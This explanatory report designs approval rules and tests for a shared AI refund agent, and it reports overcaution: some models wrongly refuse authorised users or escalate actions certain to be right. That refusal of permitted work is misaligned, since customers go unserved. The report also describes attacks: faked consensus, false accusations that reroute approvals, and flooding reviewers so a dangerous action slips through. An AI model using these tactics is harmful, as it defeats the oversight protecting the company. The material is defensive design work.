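A quorum rule requires a fixed number of approvals from a defined group of people. Until now, the company has required only one approver for a large refund. Suppose it wants more protection and is choosing between requiring approval from any three of the 12 members and requiring it from any two of the four named approvers. Suppose also that an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each account, independently of the others.

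The three-member rule fails if the attacker controls at least three of the 12 accounts. To find that probability, subtract the chances of controlling none, one or two:

1 − 0.98¹² − 12 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹ − 66 × 0.02² × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.15%

The approver rule fails if the attacker controls at least two of the four:

1 − 0.98⁴ − 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.23%

By this measure, the three-member rule is slightly safer. But if the three members in the refund example are colluding, they satisfy it every time, whereas their votes don't count under the approver rule.

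| Who must approve | Chance that stolen accounts are enough | If the three members collude | Chance that enough people answer the same day, if each does with probability 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 12 members | 0.15% | Always fails | Over 99.9% |
| 1 of 4 named approvers | 7.8% | Holds | 99.8% |
| 2 of 4 named approvers | 0.23% | Holds | 97.3% |
| 3 of 4 named approvers | 0.003% | Holds | 81.9% |

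Requiring two approvals instead of one greatly reduces the danger from stolen accounts and causes few extra delays, but requiring a third would leave nearly one refund in five waiting overnight. Expanding the list from four approvers to eight, with any two still able to approve a refund, would raise the failure rate from 0.23% to 1.0% and the number of pairs who could collude from six to 28.

The 2% figure is invented, and real break-ins are not independent. If there were a 1% chance that someone could break into the company's login system and control every account, every rule in the table would have a failure rate above 1%.

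Most published quorum rules for AI agents are designs that haven't been tested in experiments. In *Provable Compliance* (2026), two people must approve a file of bank payments, and the software pays only if both approvals refer to exactly the same file. This prevents someone from combining one approver's "yes" to a $50 refund with another's "yes" to $18,000.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes a rule in which a payment needs signatures from an AI assistant and from either the human who requested it or an underwriter. Copying this rule into the refund channel would be a mistake, because if the agent believed the three members, it would sign, and one of them could sign as the requester.

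### Confirmation by a second route

When a supplier emails new bank details, a careful finance department confirms them by calling the supplier on a number it already has, because a fake email may also contain a fake number. In the live trials, Doug and Mira checked a report of a stolen account by messaging that same account, a mistake Shapira and colleagues call circular verification.

A "yes" in the refund thread is weak evidence for a similar reason, since anyone in the channel can type it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if the approval could not have come from a compromised agent and covers exactly what the agent then does. European payment rules already tie a customer's confirmation code to the amount and the recipient, so changing either invalidates the code.

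Kodathala and colleagues also tested what an approver should see, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description of the action, and 98% when software generated the description from the action itself. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. Moving the confirmation to a second device added no measurable protection beyond the software-generated description. No people acted as approvers, so finance staff might do better or worse.

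An approval should also work only once. An early version of Jing's system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. After Jing made approvals single-use, the system blocked every attempt.

### Delays and private polls

A delay gives people time to catch a mistake before it becomes permanent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a clearance period before transactions between different organizations' agents take effect, but does not test one. How much a delay helps depends on whether anyone checks the payment in the meantime. At Arup, the employee contacted head office about a week after the fraud began, so holding each transfer for a day would probably not have saved the money.

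The refund software could notify all four approvers when the delay begins and let any one of them cancel. Two people would then have to agree to a payment, but one could stop it. The drawback is that a single careless or malicious approver could block every large refund. Delays also suit some actions better than others. NIST warns organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization when public safety depends on an immediate response.

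Private polls are useful when the group has the right to decide something, such as the day for the weekly summary. The agent can message each member separately and hide the answers until the poll closes. It should report members who don't answer as silent, not count them as agreeing. A poll can also test a claim that "everyone agreed", because the agent asks all 12 members instead of relying on the three who spoke up.

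People's answers become less independent when they see what others think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011) found in an experiment with 144 people that even mild social influence could make a group's estimates less useful. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) disputes how general this effect is, citing earlier evidence that feedback can improve estimates if people first answer privately. Collecting first answers privately is compatible with both papers.

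AI agents also copy one another's votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), agents voted on answers to difficult science questions. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when agents could see the running count.

*POIROT* (2026) had agents vote on which of them had caused a failure in their joint work. In one set of trading tasks, letting the agents read one another's reports before voting raised the share of unanimous votes from 0% to 55%, while accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. In a set of rehabilitation tasks, unanimity also rose sharply, but accuracy changed by about five points or less.

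A private poll cannot undo a plan that people made before it began, because the three members would give the same false answer privately.

### A complete rule for the refund agent

An escalation rule specifies when the agent must stop and refer a request, to whom, and by what route. With two approvals now required, the company's rule could read as follows:

1. **Trigger.** The payment software stops any refund that would bring a customer's total for the past 30 days above $500, unless two approvers have approved that exact refund. The agent's own confidence makes no difference.
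2. **Message in the channel.** The agent writes: "I can't issue this refund yet. It needs two approvals from finance's list, and none are recorded. I've asked the approvers and will post their decision here. There's no need to send the request again."
3. **Contact.** The software chooses two approvers in rotation and sends each a request through the payment system, which they open with their company login. The request shows the customer, the amount, the receiving account, the members who asked and any approvals on record. The agent's summary appears separately, with a label. Neither approver sees the other's answer before giving their own.
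4. **While waiting.** The payment system stores the exact request, and any change to it cancels existing approvals. The agent continues with other work and adds new messages about the refund to the open request. If an approver refuses, the agent reports the reason and does not try another tool, another agent or several smaller payments.
5. **If an approver is absent.** After four working hours, the software asks the remaining approvers. If it still lacks two approvals after two working days, it closes the request without paying and tells the member who handles the customer.
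6. **If an approver is involved.** The software excludes anyone who asked for the refund or would benefit from it. If fewer than two approvers remain, it asks deputies whom finance named in advance.
7. **If an approver's account may be stolen.** The payment waits while the security team calls the approver on the number in the staff directory. An accusation in the chat can't transfer the decision to anyone else.

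The channel message contains no accusations and makes clear that members won't get anywhere by repeating themselves. The last part of the rule prevents a false report about an approver from causing a payment, though the report can still delay one. Without that part, colluders could accuse three of the four approvers to get the request sent to deputies they had already won over.

Several parts of the rule come from existing designs for agent software. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the full request, lets the agent do other tasks while approval is pending, and resumes from the saved request once it is approved. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets an organization choose whether an unanswered request ends or stays on hold, and neither option treats silence as approval.

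The trigger does not depend on the agent's confidence, though many escalation rules do. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent minimizes its expected cost by escalating whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of a wrong action)

If asking the approvers costs $20 of their time, the threshold for acting without asking is 67% for a $60 refund and 99.9% for an $18,000 refund. In the earlier example, even five independent reports raised the chance that finance had approved to only 99%, so the agent should still ask about the $18,000 refund.

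Models don't apply such thresholds consistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told each model how accurate its predictions were likely to be. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It ranged from 53% for GPT-5 mini to over 100% for two other models, which would usually escalate even a prediction certain to be right.

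Fake consensus is an attempt to raise the agent's confidence, so confidence alone is a particularly bad trigger for escalation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a better rule, which is to escalate if confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds the agent's limit. Any one of these is enough, so a refund above the limit goes to the approvers even if the agent is confident.

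### The cost of asking

Every escalation makes someone wait. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba. Chats that an AI agent passed to a human because it could not handle the request lasted 40.8% longer than comparable chats that a human handled from the start. For refunds, the company can reduce the wait by having the agent contact the approvers immediately, without debating the members first.

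An agent can also become too cautious when other people are present. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorized users correctly when they were alone with it, but only 60.3% when others, including attackers, were in the conversation. A shared agent that behaved this way would wrongly refuse many authorized users.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the company receives 1,000 genuine requests for large refunds and two false ones a year, each for $18,000. A system that misses 10% of false requests would lose an average of $3,600 a year. If a stricter system missed none but wrongly refused 11.1% of genuine requests, as Jing's system did with harmless tasks, 111 customers would be left waiting each year, and the company might reasonably prefer to lose the $3,600.

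Approvers also become less careful when they receive too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

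Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. But users of the coding agent also approve real requests almost automatically. They approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, while they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command, but they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

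Letting people set the rules does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent later took 148 actions beyond what they had requested, and they had approved 133 of these when asked. A firm ban on refunds to new bank accounts would therefore protect the company more reliably than a rule to ask about each one.

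An attacker can exploit approvers' fatigue by flooding them with requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. If an attacker submits 50 harmless actions before a dangerous one and the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, the reviewer handles about 44 of them first, and the dangerous action gets through about 40% of the time. If the system escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the reviewer handles about 13 first and catches the dangerous one.

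In the same simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action was escalated, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were escalated. These results follow from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, which he did not measure in people. Given how Anthropic's testers behaved, though, it is plausible that escalating everything lets more dangerous actions through than escalating only some.

The refund software can resist flooding by combining duplicate requests and limiting how many each member can have open. A limit for the whole channel would be worse, because the three members could use it up and block everyone else's refunds. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limits in the seven agent systems where they could measure flooding within a single run. Their own system had limits, but flooding still succeeded against a simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the time.

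### A test that includes real approvals

A developer can test the refund agent in a copy of the channel with a payment tool that moves no real money. Some of the software needs only simple checks. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends confirming that the system stops before the action has any effect, and that it obeys both an approval and a rejection. These checks should give the same result every time, but the model's behavior varies, so measuring it takes many runs.

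The gate should be off in some of these runs. Otherwise the developer would learn that the gate works, but not whether the three members had persuaded the model. The main test could vary four things:

| What to vary | Settings to compare | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | One account posts the claim three times, or three accounts post it once each | Whether extra speakers add anything to repetition |
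| Unanimity | Nobody objects, or one member writes that finance has not approved | Whether one objection protects the agent |
| Verified roles | The software shows only names, or also shows who is an approver | Whether reliable role labels help |
| Timing | All messages arrive within a minute, or over three days | Whether sustained pressure works better |

The test that compares one account with three should keep the messages and their order identical and change only who sends them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) uses a similar design for question answering, with one, two, three or six copies of a wrong answer. It also places the answer in a web page or a corrupted log, where nobody appears to be speaking. The developer could put "finance approved" in an old file to see whether the agent responds to the group or just to the words.

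The channel should have 12 members in every condition, because the presence of other people can itself change a model's behavior. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected secrets less well when other users joined the attacker, while GPT-5.2 protected them better.

In half of the runs, the payment system should contain two genuine approvals. The members can send the same messages as before, but now the agent should pay. Without these runs, an agent that refuses every request would look perfect. The developer should also include near misses, such as valid approvals for a different customer or for $1,800 instead of $18,000.

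For each run, the developer should record whether the agent tried to pay, whether it said finance had approved, and what it told the approvers.

### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the agent wrongly tries to pay in 5% of runs when one account repeats the claim and in 10% when three accounts make it. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

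Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average, 7.5%. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The value 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is about 435 runs per condition. Smaller failure rates need far more runs, and large differences need far fewer:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs needed per condition |
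|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |

Testing every combination of the four factors in the earlier table requires 16 conditions. At 435 runs each, that is 6,960 runs without a genuine approval and another 6,960 with one. If the developer only wants the average effect of each factor, 55 runs per condition are enough, because each factor then has 440 runs at each setting. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether an objection helps more against three accounts than against one, takes about four times as many runs to detect an effect of the same size.

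These numbers hold only if the runs are independent, but 435 runs of a single conversation would mostly show how the agent handles that conversation. The developer should write many versions of the scenario, run each one under every condition and compare the results in pairs, as Yang and colleagues do. Each version also needs several runs, because Jing found that models gave consistent decisions on only 48.7% to 71.3% of repeated cases, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

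Repeated runs of one version add less information than new versions do. The required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of runs per version and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same version. With 20 runs per version and a correlation of 0.1, the developer would need about 1,260 runs per condition instead of 435.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If an agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs would be

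0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to false refusals.

Scripted tests can be run thousands of times, but they won't include the new arguments that real colleagues would invent. A trial with people could compare teams of three with individuals who may each send as many messages as a whole team. Each team counts as one observation, however many messages it sends. If individuals succeed 20% of the time and teams 50%, the trial needs 39 individuals and 39 teams, or 156 people in total. If the rates are 5% and 10%, it needs 1,740 people, so differences that small can probably be measured only with scripted tests.
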